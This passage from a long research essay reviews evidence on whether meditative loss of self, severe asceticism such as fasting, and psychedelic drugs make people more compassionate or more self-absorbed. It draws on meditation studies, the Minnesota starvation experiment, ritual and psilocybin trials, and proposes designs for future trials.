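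Lindahl and Britton later added eight people and examined changes in the sense of self, which 49 of the 68 had experienced. One woman on retreat forgot her own name. When other people mentioned an ice cream they liked, she wondered how they knew what they liked. Another woman felt for a year that she was outside her body, eight to ten inches to the right. She kissed her two young children and put them to bed as usual, but "couldn't feel anything about them". She compared it to being in hell. Defenders of the loss view think the feeling she had lost is an essential part of caring for someone.

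The most common change, reported by 34 of the 49, was a weaker boundary between oneself and other people or the world. This may not make people kinder, although on Wetlesen's reading Śāntideva's bodhisattva regards others as part of himself. One man's self expanded to include his meditation cushion, and he felt trampled on when people walked near it. Another felt other people's emotions painfully, as if those people were inside him, but he was too disoriented to tell what the emotions were, so the experience did not help him understand anyone. On Singer's definitions, this is closer to emotional contagion than to empathy.

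The more kinds of change people reported, the more likely they were to have impaired functioning (r = 0.35). This counts somewhat against the idea that a more complete loss of self is better. But the researchers recorded impairment separately for each change, so someone with four changes had more chances to report impairment than someone with one. Weakened boundaries impaired 24 percent of the people who had them, and losing the basic feeling of existing impaired 50 percent.

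Meditators may also lose innate desires. *Dietary changes as a risk factor and remedy for meditation-related challenges*, a 2025 study from the same project, reports that many people lost their appetite when their perception or sense of self changed. One woman on a silent retreat ate very little and sat up all night meditating. She felt "one with everything", lost her sense of identity and ended up in hospital. Hunger and lack of sleep may have contributed to her altered state, so her case does not show that losing her sense of self took away her appetite.

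### Awakening and depersonalisation

In depersonalisation, people feel that their thoughts, feelings or bodies are unreal or do not belong to them. Some descriptions of awakening are very similar. Clinicians often told participants in Martin's study that their accounts resembled depersonalisation, except that the experience was positive.

Lindahl and Britton found that people sometimes interpreted each kind of change as a Buddhist insight, but the same kind could also look like an illness. Some people decided that a frightening experience had been progress once it was stable and under their control, while others changed their minds in the opposite direction. One man did see a difference in the experience itself, because when his hand stopped feeling like his own, he had none of the clarity he associated with insight into selflessness. The philosopher Miri Albahari thinks that a state resembling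 total depersonalisation could bring insight without being pathological, but accepts that defenders of this idea need to show how.

Distress, poor functioning and loss of control are sensible signs for a clinician deciding whether someone needs treatment, but they are less useful for judging the effect on other people. If the mother who felt nothing for her children had been blissful instead of miserable, she might have called her condition awakening, and her children would have been no better off. They need her to still notice when one of them is upset and do something about it, even when that is not part of the routine.

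### Byrnes on the mind's model of itself

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who has done very little meditation himself, has tried to explain how people can lose the sense of being an agent and still act. He proposes that the brain builds a model to predict the world, including its own activity. In most people this model contains what he calls the Active Self, an inner agent that seems to want things and to cause thoughts and actions without itself being fully caused by anything. Byrnes thinks that in awakening the brain stops using this concept, so thoughts and actions seem to arise from their own causes.

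He compares this to telling Julius Caesar that Jupiter does not make lightning. Caesar might conclude that there is no lightning, because he has no other explanation. Similarly, people who hear that someone has no inner agent expect a zombie, but the brain processes that produced the person's behaviour are still there. This would explain the executive at Location 4. If the processes behind affection are also still there, a mother could stop feeling that there is an "I" who loves her child and still go to the child when it cries.

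Byrnes also explains why awakened people feel less anxious. Ordinarily, noticing that I am anxious makes me think of myself as an anxious person with an anxious body, which makes the anxiety worse. Without the Active Self, noticing the feeling no longer makes it worse. The original reason for worrying remains, so a woman could still be anxious about her ill friend without also being anxious about her own anxiety. This possibility would appeal to defenders of the liberation view, because it removes the part of her distress that does her friend no good.

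But Byrnes points out that unpleasant feelings also force people to attend to problems they would rather ignore. A person with too little anxiety might neglect something important, so he thinks whether less anxiety would be an improvement depends on the person. He is also wary of people's satisfaction with awakening, because he says he would be just as delighted if he brainwashed himself into caring only about paperclips.

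His account relies heavily on Martin's interviews, so its fit with them is not independent support. One meditator objected that equanimity makes even pleasant sensations better, which a theory about interrupting anxiety does not explain. The account also does not explain why some people who lose their sense of self feel constant love and others feel nothing.

### Testing people before and after

Martin reports that he later produced the change in some people with a four-month course of meditation and positive psychology. Researchers could therefore test volunteers, randomly assign them to such a course or to an active control group, and test them again several years later. They would need to keep following people who dropped out or became ill, since those who stay in touch may be the happiest with the result.

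Before the course, each volunteer would name the people and causes that mattered most to them. Afterwards the researchers would check how much time and money the volunteer still gave to these, and ask relatives how attentive the volunteer had been. The researchers would also test generosity to strangers with real money instead of an imaginary medicine.

The liberation view would gain a good deal of support if people who lost their sense of self gave more to strangers and stayed as attentive to their families, while others on the same course changed less. The loss view would gain support if they said they were full of love but their relatives reported getting less attention. If neither their giving nor their relationships changed, awakening would mainly be a change in how life feels to the person living it. Researchers should pay particular attention to people who later lose the state, and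 ask both them and their families what they think of the way those people behaved while in it.

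## Whether severe self-denial fosters compassion or preoccupation with oneself

Renunciants try to change their desires by giving up what most people want. Catholic monks and nuns vow poverty, chastity and obedience, giving up property, marriage and much of their freedom to decide what to do. Many ascetics also fast, sleep little, keep silent or put up with cold. They usually hope that a desire will weaken if they stop satisfying it, and that they will then be able to love God or other people more. But a hungry person may think about food all day, and someone who fasts well may become proud of it.

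The monk John Cassian, in *Institutes (Book V)*, treats fasting as basic training. He thought that a full stomach encourages lust and clouds the mind, and that a monk who cannot resist a snack cannot resist stronger temptations. William James, in *The Varieties of Religious Experience II*, quotes a more extreme programme by John of the Cross, a sixteenth-century Spanish mystic. John told his readers to choose whatever was hardest and least pleasant, to avoid satisfying joy, hope, fear and grief. He held that the soul's desires are the only cause of its troubles.

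### The Buddha's years of starvation

The Buddha tried extreme self-denial and gave it up. In *The Longer Discourse to Saccaka*, he recalls holding his breath until his head felt as if someone were slicing it open, and then living on a handful of soup at a time. When he touched his belly, he could feel his spine. He decided that nobody could have gone further and that he had gained nothing by it. Then he remembered a calm, happy state he had once entered while sitting under a tree, and asked himself why he was afraid of a pleasure that had nothing to do with sensuality. He ate rice and porridge to get strong enough to meditate. Five monks attending him left in disgust because they thought he had gone back to luxury.

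The Buddha explains the failure of severe asceticism by comparing awakening to lighting a fire. Wet wood will not light, whether it is in water or on dry land. Someone who has given up pleasures but still wants them is like wet wood on dry land. Someone who has stopped wanting them is like dry wood, and can reach awakening with or without pain. The pain that ascetics inflict on themselves therefore does not bring awakening, as they expect it to. The Buddha taught a middle way between indulging the senses and tormenting the body.

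Another early discourse, Vipassana Fellowship's *The Bodhisatta's Austerities*, describes how he treated others during this period. He pitied even the creatures in a drop of water and watched every step so as not to hurt anything. Yet whenever he saw a cowherd or someone gathering sticks, he ran from thicket to thicket so that neither would see the other. Boys spat on him and poked sticks into his ears, and he felt no hatred. He was gentle, but he did not help anyone. His followers preserved these stories partly to show that the middle way was better, so the stories are weak evidence of how extreme asceticism affects people in general.

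The Jains, rivals of the early Buddhists, had more faith in austerity. A note in Dhamma.gift's *Majjhima Nikāya*, a collection of Buddhist discourses, gives their basic tenet as the belief that people gain pleasure through pain. Jains themselves say austerity wears away the karma that past actions have attached to the soul. Their monks and nuns vow not to harm any living thing, lie, steal, have sex or own anything. The first vow makes concern for other creatures part of self-denial, and some monks sweep insects out of their path. But the vow mainly requires them to avoid doing harm. Jain laypeople, who live less austerely, are the ones who run shelters for sick animals.

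### Breaking a fast for a guest

When Cassian came to Egypt in the late fourth century, he was surprised that the desert monks stopped fasting whenever he visited, except on Wednesdays and Fridays. One of them explained that he could fast at any time but could not keep his guest forever. Another had already eaten with six visitors and said he was still hungry. A third never ate alone, and would wait up to five days to find a stranger at church to bring home for a meal. Patheos' *On Hospitality* quotes an old monk who tells his visitors that a person who eats out of love "fulfils two commandments", because he gives up his own will and feeds his brothers.

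Monastery of Christ in the Desert's *Sayings & Stories of the Desert Fathers* includes a story about a strict hermit whose visitors made him eat at the wrong time. When the brothers asked whether this had upset him, he answered that he was upset when he did his own will. On this view, keeping a fast can be self-indulgent, because it can be a way of doing one's own will.

The monks also learned to distrust long fasts. In Christianity Today's *Diet for Large Soul* (1999), an old monk says that the fathers had tried going without food for days, even a week, and found it better to eat a little every day. Cassian adds that excessive fasting left monks too tired to pray, and that those who relaxed too much afterwards became gluttons. He wanted them to eat ordinary bread and keep their fasts secret, since an unusual diet would attract admiration. He thought fasting did an angry or slanderous monk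 no good, and that such a man would do better to give up slander than food.

After their guests left, the monks made up for the meal by eating and sleeping less, so they were still keeping track of their own self-denial to some extent, but they did feed the guests. These stories are better evidence of what the monks admired than of how they usually behaved, but a community that tells them gives its members a reason to notice when someone else is hungry.

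### James on useful and useless saints

James thought that ascetics deny themselves for different reasons. By his account, some are bored with comfort and some find sensual pleasure impure. Others make sacrifices out of love for God, punish themselves out of guilt, act on a compulsion or, in rare cases, enjoy pain. One of his correspondents, an agnostic, used to get out of his warm bed at night and stand in the cold to prove his manhood. John Cennick, an eighteenth-century Methodist preacher, thought dry bread too good for a sinner like him and ate acorns and grass. Neither man did this for anyone else's benefit. Because ascetics' motives differ so much, self-denial is unlikely to affect their compassion in the same way.

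James judged saints largely by their usefulness to other people. He admitted that they sometimes waste their kindness on people who exploit it, but he thought they also reform people whom everyone else has given up on, by treating them as if they were already good. He recommended voluntary poverty because someone who is not afraid of being poor can support an unpopular cause without worrying about losing a salary or a promotion. Weaker desires could plausibly benefit others in this way, and it does not require suffering for its own sake.

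He thought devotion became harmful in people with narrow minds. His main example is Louis of Gonzaga, the heir to an Italian princely house, who joined the Jesuits at 17. Louis disliked being alone with his own mother. When his father died, he sent her stilted letters of spiritual advice. If people asked how many brothers and sisters he had, he had to count them. When a roommate ran out of paper, Louis would not give him a sheet without permission from their superior.

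James could find nothing better to say of Louis's saintliness. But he leaves out that Louis died in 1591 of an illness he caught while nursing victims of an epidemic in Rome. Defenders of the loss view can cite Louis's apparent distance from his family, including his mother, while defenders of the liberation view can cite his care for sick strangers.

James found the monastic ideal of obedience hard to understand. A Jesuit manual he quotes tells monks that they can do no wrong while they obey, because God will blame the superior for any bad order. It cites a learned man who would rather pick up straws under orders all his life than choose great works of charity for himself, because obeying would assure him that he was doing God's will. Such a monk has given up much of his self-will, but he also has less reason to ask whether his orders help or hurt anyone.

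### Six months of hunger in Minnesota

In 1944 and 1945, researchers at the University of Minnesota underfed healthy young men to learn how to help famine victims recover. The volunteers were conscientious objectors to the Second World War. The recruiting brochure had a picture of children on the front and included the question "Will you starve that they be better fed?" One volunteer, a 26-year-old Quaker named Marshall Sutton, says in History News Network's *The Minnesota starvation experiment* that he wanted to "identify with the suffering in the world". More than 400 men applied and the researchers took 36, according to Science Norway's *The starved men developed symptoms resembling eating disorders*.

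In the study reported in *Experimental Starvation in Man* (Keys, Brozek and colleagues, 1945), church committees vouched for each man's integrity and interest in relief work. The men ate normally for three months, then spent six months on about 1,400 fewer calories a day while keeping up a programme of walking, study and chores. The 34 who completed this stage lost an average of 16.8 kg, or 24 percent of their weight. By the end they were too weak and apathetic to do all their chores, which had taken about 15 hours a week, and they had mostly stopped their 25 hours of weekly study.

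The men also became indecisive and reluctant to plan or join social activities, according to *Might Starvation-Induced Adaptations in Muscle Mass, Muscle Morphology and Muscle Function Contribute*. They thought, read and talked about food obsessively, according to Smith's *Similarities and differences regarding acute anorexia nervosa and semi-starvation* (2023). InsideOut Institute's *Effects of Starvation* (2022) reports that they spent much of the day planning their rations, and that towards the end they ate in silence and took two hours over their food. *Does Hunger Contribute to Socioeconomic Gradients in Behavior?* reports that they were irritable and that some had violent impulses or went on spending sprees, but that these symptoms disappeared once they had enough to eat.

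The men had volunteered out of compassion, but they became less interested in the people around them. Hunger is innate, and leaving it unsatisfied for months made them want food more. This fits the Buddha's experience better than John of the Cross's advice. A learned desire, such as wanting expensive clothes, might still fade in someone who stops buying them and avoids the shops.

Nobody measured the men's compassion directly, and they may have kept more of it than their behaviour suggests. Nearly all of them completed the six months, and Keys and colleagues thought the men's belief in the importance of their work was very valuable. A man can apparently remain committed to famine victims in Europe while losing patience with his roommate. The study had no well-fed comparison group, and the men lived in the laboratory and could not go out unaccompanied. But they had already lived there for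 three months on a normal diet, so confinement is unlikely to explain most of the change.

The experiment is less informative about moderate fasting, because a monk who eats one adequate meal a day may be hungry every afternoon without losing a quarter of his weight. It also did not reproduce the worst famines. The men ate 1,600 to 1,800 calories a day, whereas some prisoners in Nazi camps got 400 to 800 or fewer for years, as *One Page in the History of Starvation and Refeeding* points out.

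### Giving to charity after a painful ritual

A short ordeal may affect people differently. During the Hindu festival of Thaipusam in Mauritius, some devotees perform the Kavadi, piercing their bodies with needles and skewers and walking in procession to a temple. In *Extreme Rituals Promote Prosociality* (2013), the anthropologist Dimitris Xygalatas and his colleagues compared this ritual with a gentler one of singing and collective prayer.

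UConn Today's *The Puzzle of Extreme Rituals* explains how researchers measured generosity. They gave each participant ten 20-rupee coins, about two days' wages for an unskilled worker, for completing a survey, and then a chance to donate to charity. The answers were anonymous, but the researchers could match each donation to a survey. Xygalatas says that people who had performed the painful ritual, and the friends and relatives who had only watched it, gave more than twice as much as those who had taken part in the gentler one.

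The onlookers' generosity is hard to explain by self-denial, because they had not denied themselves anything. They may have felt sympathy for the people in pain, or felt closer to everyone there. Rees, in *Extreme rituals promote prosociality*, quotes the researchers' view that the more intense ritual strengthened participants' national identity, which Mauritians of other religions share. If either explanation is right, the ritual aroused concern for others rather than weakening desire. The study measured only one donation, from money that people had just received, so it cannot show whether they were more generous a month later.

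The Mauritian ordeal was much shorter than the Minnesotan one, which may be why the Mauritian group gave generously while the men in Minnesota withdrew. But the two groups also differed in what they suffered, where they lived and what the researchers measured, so the comparison is only suggestive. The men in Minnesota turned inwards despite having good company and a good cause, which counts against the idea that these are enough to prevent this. The Buddha had neither while he was hiding from cowherds, and he deliberately kept his distance from other people.

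Whatever happens to the ascetic's desires, it also matters who benefits from the sacrifice. One of the desert elders advised a monk to work as hard as he could to provide for people in need. A monk who skips a meal can feed someone else by giving the food away. If he skips it to beat his own record, he gains another achievement to protect without feeding anyone.

### Unusual people and ordinary fasts

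Ascetics are unusual people to begin with, which makes it hard to tell what asceticism does to them. James thought that some people need hardship to feel alive and turn this need against themselves when they become religious. A monk's harshness or kindness may predate his vows. In Mauritius, people chose which ritual to attend, and those who chose the Kavadi may already have been more devout or more generous. PsyPost's *New psychology research sheds light on how social hierarchies influence extreme collective* (2022) reports that social standing also affects how people take part. Most of this research is on men, who perform the most extreme acts. The Minnesota researchers largely avoided the problem of self-selection by following the same men from before their food was cut, though such idealistic volunteers may not be typical.

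Researchers could similarly test novices before they enter a monastery and ask their families about them for years afterwards. They would need to include those who leave. A good comparison group would be people who applied to the same monastery but could not enter for a reason unrelated to their character, such as a lack of rooms. In Mauritius, researchers could randomly choose whether to offer people who have already vowed to perform the Kavadi the chance to donate before or after it.

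Ramadan offers another test, because Muslims fast from dawn to sunset and the month moves through the seasons. In many countries, the same people fast for far longer each day in some years than in others, and they do not choose the length. If long fasts make people more compassionate, they should give more and quarrel less in years when Ramadan falls in summer. Researchers would have to allow for the heat and for yearly changes in income.

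### Scruples and self-starvation

Scrupulosity is a persistent, anxious fear of having sinned, which clinicians often treat as a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder. James quotes a young nun who asked whether she should keep silent during recreation, in case she sinned in conversation without noticing. Louis once reproached himself for glancing at a companion. People this anxious about doing wrong can seem very considerate, but much of their attention is on their own conduct. Silence might have stopped the nun from gossiping, but she would also have been unable to ask a lonely sister how she was.

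Someone can withdraw even further and be happy about it. James describes a 68-year-old woman who decided that her fellow churchgoers lived on too low a plane and left the church. She moved into a small room at the top of a boarding house, where she wrote booklets on holiness and was quite content. Like the woman on retreat who was at peace about her sick brother, she was a poor judge of how her practice had affected her relations with other people.

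Fasting can also get out of control. Catherine of Siena, a fourteenth-century Italian saint, ate less and less and died at 33. She also nursed the sick and tried to stop wars between Christians, so extreme fasting did not simply make her self-absorbed. But her compassion had limits. James notes that she hoped to unite Christians by sending them on a crusade against the Turks.

Historians cannot diagnose Catherine with confidence, but modern research suggests how a religious fast might become self-starvation. Smith argues that starvation itself causes some symptoms of anorexia nervosa, including obsessive thoughts about food. Unlike the listless men in Minnesota, many people with anorexia become restless and very active as they lose weight. One patient said the less she weighed, the more energy she had. Someone with the same tendency who was fasting for God could easily mistake that energy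 for a sign of grace and eat even less.

By then, the person fasting may be unable to judge whether to stop, so it helps if someone else can tell them to eat. Catherine's confessor urged her to eat, but she told him she could not. Louis's superiors did limit his bodily penances, and James writes that this was his greatest penance.

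## Whether psychedelics change values in a particular direction

A psychedelic can weaken a person's sense of self within two hours, while ascetics may spend years trying to become less preoccupied with themselves. Many people say they care more about others after taking one. If the drugs increased concern for others in people with very different values and in very different surroundings, that would support the liberation view. On the amplifier view, the direction of the change should depend on what people already valued or who was with them.

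### From mystical experience to changed values

Much of the evidence for a prosocial effect comes from trials by the American psychopharmacologist Roland Griffiths. Schmid and Liechti (2018), in *Long-lasting subjective effects of LSD in normal subjects*, describe an early trial in which 30 people who had never taken a hallucinogen took a high dose of psilocybin in one session and methylphenidate, a stimulant, in another. The researchers were interested in "mystical-type" experiences, in which everything seems united and sacred in a way that is hard to put into words. According to *Psychedelic unselfing*, the volunteers still reported being more altruistic 14 months later, and these experiences statistically accounted for the change.

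Other groups have found similar results. In *The phenomenology of psilocybin's experience mediates subsequent persistent psychological effects*, 39 people scored higher after psilocybin than after a placebo on every positive scale of a questionnaire about lasting effects, including one about altruism. *Characterization and prediction of acute and sustained response to psychedelic psilocybin* describes a meditation retreat where some participants took psilocybin and others took a placebo. Participants who felt the boundaries of the self dissolve more completely reported larger changes in their attitudes four months later.

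*Psychedelic unselfing*, by the Finnish philosopher Juuso Kähönen, tries to explain why the change should go in this direction. Kähönen thinks self-centred people notice mainly what affects them, and so underrate everything else. When a psychedelic weakens this habit, he argues, people have attention to spare for other things and can see what is valuable about them. He calls this weakening "unselfing", a term he takes from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch. He therefore expects people to move towards what the psychologist Shalom Schwartz calls self-transcendent values, which include benevolence (concern for one's own group) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature).

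The argument gives a reason for values to shift away from the self, but it doesn't show that they will shift towards other people. Kähönen's opening example is a businessman who had been interested only in business and thanked Albert Hofmann, the chemist who first made LSD, because he now cared about art, literature, philosophy and religion. He may also have become kinder to his employees, but he didn't thank Hofmann for that. A nationalist could also become more benevolent in Schwartz's sense by caring more about his own nation. Kähönen accepts that only some psychedelic experiences change values in the way he describes, and that a person's circumstances may stop the change from lasting.

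### Empathy while the drug is acting

Laboratory studies have mostly tested people while they were still under the influence of a psychedelic. In the Multifaceted Empathy Test, participants look at photographs of people in emotional situations. They say what each person is feeling, which tests cognitive empathy, and how much they feel for that person, which tests emotional empathy.

Peled-Avron, Aday and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analytic analysis of the acute effects of MDMA on empathy*, pooled four placebo-controlled studies of MDMA, or ecstasy, with 102 people. The drug slightly increased emotional empathy (0.29, on much the same scale as d) and had no reliable effect on cognitive empathy (0.09). In nine studies with 294 people, it made participants worse at recognising fear (−0.24) and anger (−0.23) in facial expressions, though the anger result showed signs of publication bias. So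 someone on MDMA may feel warmly towards a frightened person without noticing that they are afraid.

*Modulation of Social Cognition via Hallucinogens and “Entactogens”*, a review of controlled experiments, reports that psilocybin and LSD both increase emotional empathy, and that LSD makes people worse at working out what others are feeling. Neither psilocybin nor a moderate dose of MDMA changed people's answers to moral dilemmas.

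The few tests of generosity are more encouraging. Schmid and Bershad (2024) report in *Altered States and Social Bonds* that MDMA and LSD led people to allocate more money to others, and that MDMA increased cooperation. But in one of the MDMA experiments, people became more generous only to friends, not to strangers. On the liberation view, the largest change should be in how people treat strangers and enemies.

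*Psilocybin and MDMA reduce costly punishment in the Ultimatum Game* (Gabay, Carhart-Harris and colleagues, 2018) found that both drugs made people less willing to give up money to punish an unfair offer. Citalopram had the same effect, and here too it is unclear whether the change is an improvement. The psilocybin part had 19 participants, who all knew what they were taking.

These effects could easily wear off with the drug. *The effect of psilocybin on empathy and prosocial behavior* cites one study in which emotional empathy was still higher seven days later, but most experiments ended the same day. A week of greater empathy might still matter to someone who used it to make up with a relative. Of 19 people interviewed a year after MDMA-assisted therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder, 12 said their relationships or social lives had improved, but recovering from the disorder could have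 caused this without changing their values.

### One trial and two kinds of question

Researchers can test whether concern for others lasts by asking people how much they have changed, or by measuring their concern before and after. A London trial did both with 89 healthy volunteers, of whom 30 took 25 mg of psilocybin, 30 took 10 mg and 29 took a placebo.

*Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values* reports how much participants thought their concern for others had changed 8 and 85 days after a session with psilocybin or a placebo. They rated the change from −2 (strongly decreased) to +2 (strongly increased). After 85 days, the average was 0.66 in the 25 mg group, 0.53 in the 10 mg group and 0.15 in the placebo group. People who had felt more blissful and boundless during the session tended to report a larger increase.

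Rucker, Marwood and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of psilocybin on cognitive and emotional functions in healthy participants*, tested people before the psilocybin session and again on two later days. The tests measured empathy, social responsibility and how participants divided resources between themselves and someone else. Neither dose had a clear effect on any of these. Agreeableness, a personality trait that includes kindness, did not change either.

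The volunteers may only have thought they had changed, like the trainees in the ReSource Project who felt kinder after every module, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. On the test of dividing resources, which comes closest to behaviour, the 10 mg group scored 3.4 degrees more generous than the placebo group after eight days, partly because the placebo group had become less generous. The plausible range for this difference, from −0.05 to 6.85, includes both no increase in generosity and a useful one.

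Evidence about conduct outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. *Examining Psychedelic-Induced Changes in Social Functioning and Connectedness* describes two large studies of criminal offenders, in which those diagnosed with hallucinogen use disorder were less likely to reoffend or to be arrested for violence against a partner. However, offenders who like psychedelics may have been less violent to begin with.

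### Authoritarian attitudes from 2017 to 2026

The claim that psychedelics make people less authoritarian grew from a small finding in a survey of 893 drug users, which Matthew Nour and colleagues published in 2017. People who had taken psychedelics more often, or whose most intense experience had dissolved their sense of self more completely, held less authoritarian views. The survey could not show whether the drug use or the views came first, and someone who distrusts authority is probably more willing to take an illegal drug.

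In *Increased nature relatedness and decreased authoritarian political views after psilocybin*, Lyons and Carhart-Harris (2018) gave psilocybin twice, a week apart, to seven patients whose depression had not responded to other treatments. They tested the patients before and after, and compared them with seven healthy people who had no treatment. The patients became less authoritarian. But they knew what they were taking and had a good deal of attention from therapists, and any relief from depression might have changed their outlook. After 7 to 12 months, the decrease was no longer statistically significant. Dolan (2018) reported the study for the news site PsyPost under the headline *Psychedelic mushrooms reduce authoritarianism and boost nature relatedness, experimental study suggests*.

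Both of those researchers also worked on the follow-up, *Effects of psychedelic use on authoritarian attitudes revisited* (Simonsson, Lyons and colleagues, 2026), which analysed three further studies. In all three, people rated the same five statements, such as "Schools should teach children to obey authority", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Participants | Number | Average before | Average after |
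|---|---|---|---|
| People planning to take a psychedelic themselves | 629 at the start, 269 after two weeks, 180 after four | 1.87 | 1.79 after two weeks and after four |
| Healthy volunteers given 25 mg of psilocybin | 28 | 2.09 | 1.92 after two weeks, 1.96 after four |
| Depressed patients given psilocybin | 30 | 2.24 | 2.21 after six weeks |
| Depressed patients given escitalopram | 29 | 2.18 | 2.12 after six weeks |

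None of these changes was statistically significant. The last two rows are the most informative because they come from a single randomised trial. It compared psilocybin with escitalopram, a standard antidepressant, and patients in both groups had psychological support. The spread of the scores suggests that psilocybin is unlikely to have reduced authoritarianism by more than about 0.2 points compared with escitalopram, so the trial counts against a large effect but not a small one. *New research challenges the idea that psychedelics reduce authoritarian attitudes* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Simonsson as saying that the studies "weren't originally designed primarily to test this question".

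Simonsson and colleagues point out that their participants started with lower scores than the patients in the 2018 study, so their scores had less room to fall. This can explain only part of the result, because the lowest possible score is 1 and an average of 2.24 could have dropped by more than a point. The bigger problem with the low scores is that the samples contained few authoritarians, so the study cannot show what psilocybin does to people who revere authority.

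The results do not clearly favour the amplifier view either. Changes in patients' scores varied slightly more on psilocybin than on escitalopram (a typical spread of 0.44 points against 0.37), as that view would predict, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

Less authoritarian views would still be only indirect evidence of concern for others. A person who disagrees that people should always obey the law might object to laws that are cruel to refugees, or might want to cheat on his taxes.

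### Values after taking the drugs at home

Calder, Diehl and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in neuroticism and values after naturalistic use of psychedelics and MDMA*, asked more directly what people care about. They recruited people online who were already planning to take one of these drugs, without telling them that the survey would cover values. Participants rated the importance of twelve parts of life on a ten-point scale before the experience, then again one and four weeks after it. Seventy-four people answered after one week and 58 after four.

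After a week, people gave higher ratings to spirituality (by 1.04 points), family (0.80), citizenship and community life (0.68) and intimate relationships (0.57). After four weeks, only the family rating was still clearly higher, by 0.57. Ratings of friendship, work and environmental issues did not reliably change.

If anything, these people became more attached to their families, whereas the loss view predicts that people who weaken their self-concern will become less attached. But the study had no control group, and it measured how important people rated their families rather than how they behaved toward them.

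Calder and colleagues also looked at whether people's intentions shaped the outcome. People who took a drug to feel closer to others did not show a larger increase in social values, and having a guide present made no detectable difference. Those who had rated a value low beforehand tended to raise it most, which is the opposite of what should happen if the drugs amplify existing values. However, extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway, and people who start near the top of a scale have little room to rise. With so few participants, the study could also have missed a real effect of intentions or of having a guide.

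### Far-right users and political pluripotency

Pace and Devenot (2021), in *Right-Wing Psychedelia*, argue that psychedelics do not inherently favor any political view. They call the drugs "politically pluripotent", by analogy with stem cells that can develop into many kinds of tissue. In their view, any experience that unsettles a person's view of the world can shift their politics in any direction, depending on their circumstances.

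Their examples go back to the first Western users. The German writer Ernst Jünger, who had been an army officer and censor in occupied France, took LSD in private sessions with Hofmann. Julius Evola, an Italian fascist philosopher, experimented with drugs and still influences the far right. The anthropologist Nicolas Langlitz had his first LSD from a classmate who later represented the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland in a German state parliament. More recently, members of the Base, an international neo-Nazi group, took LSD together in a ritual in which they beheaded a stolen ram. (The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo used LSD too.)

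Pace and Devenot also explain how such people can fit a feeling that everything is connected into their existing beliefs. Someone who believes in a natural hierarchy can take the feeling as proof that everybody has a proper place in that hierarchy. Fascists already describe the nation as a single living body, so a sense of unity might make them more devoted to the nation and more hostile to people they regard as a disease in it. This is a good objection to Kähönen's argument, because the fascist has also stopped thinking only of himself.

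The cases refute the claim that psychedelics make everyone egalitarian, but they cannot show that the drugs have no tendency in either direction. Suppose LSD made seven users in ten less authoritarian and three in ten more so. Among a million users, 300,000 would become more authoritarian, so counterexamples would be easy to find even though the drug usually had the opposite effect. We also don't know how most of these men would have turned out without the drug. Jünger's politics took shape long before he met Hofmann, so his case shows at most that LSD didn't change them.

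Some evidence suggests that circumstances matter. *Psychedelic sociality* describes an online survey in which people reported more prosocial psychedelic experiences during the first wave of COVID-19, when many felt an unusual solidarity with others. But they were answering from memory, and may have recalled the mood of the time rather than the experiences themselves.

### Expectation, failed blinding and volunteers

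Psychedelic trials are hard to blind because participants can usually tell whether they have taken the drug. In the London trial, 21 of the 30 people on 25 mg had visual hallucinations, compared with 18 of 30 on 10 mg and 2 of 29 on placebo. Rucker and colleagues did not ask participants to guess which they had taken, but most could probably have guessed correctly.

People who know they have taken psilocybin may let its reputation shape their answers, especially when researchers ask how much they have changed. When researchers instead repeat a test after three months, participants would have to remember their earlier answers to exaggerate the difference. This may be why the two kinds of question gave such different results in London.

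Some researchers have raised volunteers' expectations themselves. In Griffiths's early trial, monitors spent eight hours preparing each volunteer and told them that psilocybin could increase their awareness and insight. All the volunteers took part in religious or spiritual activities, more than half of them daily. They could already fit a mystical experience into their spiritual lives, and probably had a community that would encourage them to act on it.

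Other samples are unusual in different ways. About 37 percent of the London volunteers had taken psilocybin before, compared with roughly 3 percent of the British population, and they scored well above average on openness to new experience. In Calder and colleagues' survey, the typical participant had already taken psychedelics or MDMA 12 times. Such people may have changed in earlier sessions, leaving little room for further change, or they may keep taking the drugs because the drugs suit them.

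Participants' expectations could create an apparent increase in altruism, but they poorly explain why authoritarianism scores didn't change, since people who had heard that psychedelics make users more liberal would have expected their scores to fall. The negative findings are more likely to result from small samples and from participants who had little room to change.

### A trial that could separate direction from amplification

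The trial would need participants whose values differ widely. Researchers could recruit people who had never taken a psychedelic, half of whom had given little to strangers in an earlier test with real money and half a lot. Each half should include people with authoritarian views. They would then randomly assign everyone to psilocybin or methylphenidate, which has noticeable effects that first-time users might mistake for those of a psychedelic.

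Suppose the low givers gave £10 on average before the session and the high givers gave £40. These invented figures show what each group might give a year later.

| | Low givers | High givers |
|---|---|---|
| After methylphenidate | £13 | £37 |
| After psilocybin, if it makes people more generous | £18 | £42 |
| After psilocybin, if it amplifies existing values | £8 | £42 |
| After psilocybin, if it only loosens values | £19 | £31 |

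The methylphenidate row accounts for the usual drift of extreme scores towards the average. Researchers who studied only high givers would get £42 whether psilocybin made everyone more generous or amplified people's existing tendencies. To tell the two apart, they need to include people who start out with little concern for others, who are the least likely to join a trial of psychedelics. Recruiters could pay them well and describe the study as research on mood and decision-making, provided they were honest about the drugs and their risks.

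The guides matter too, but Simonsson and colleagues had no information about the politics of the people who looked after their participants. A trial should use guides with varied views, assign them at random and ask them not to discuss morality or politics. *Evaluating the Potential Use of Serotonergic Psychedelics in Autism Spectrum Disorder* lists a later Griffiths trial with 75 people that varied the dose and the amount of support for spiritual practice. A similar design could show whether an increase in generosity depends on that support.

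Before the session, participants should say how they expect to change, and afterwards they should guess which drug they took. If people who took methylphenidate but believed it was psilocybin became more generous, the increase would give an idea of the effect of expectation alone. The researchers should also let participants give to members of a group they dislike, since kindness to friends could come from loyalty rather than universal concern.

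Such a trial would need about 250 people on each drug to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a medium difference (d = 0.5) between psilocybin's effects on low and high givers. The London trial had 89 people in all, but it showed that up to six people can take psilocybin in the same room at once, each with their own therapist, which would lower the cost of a trial of 500.

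## How medicines and brain implants change desires by accident

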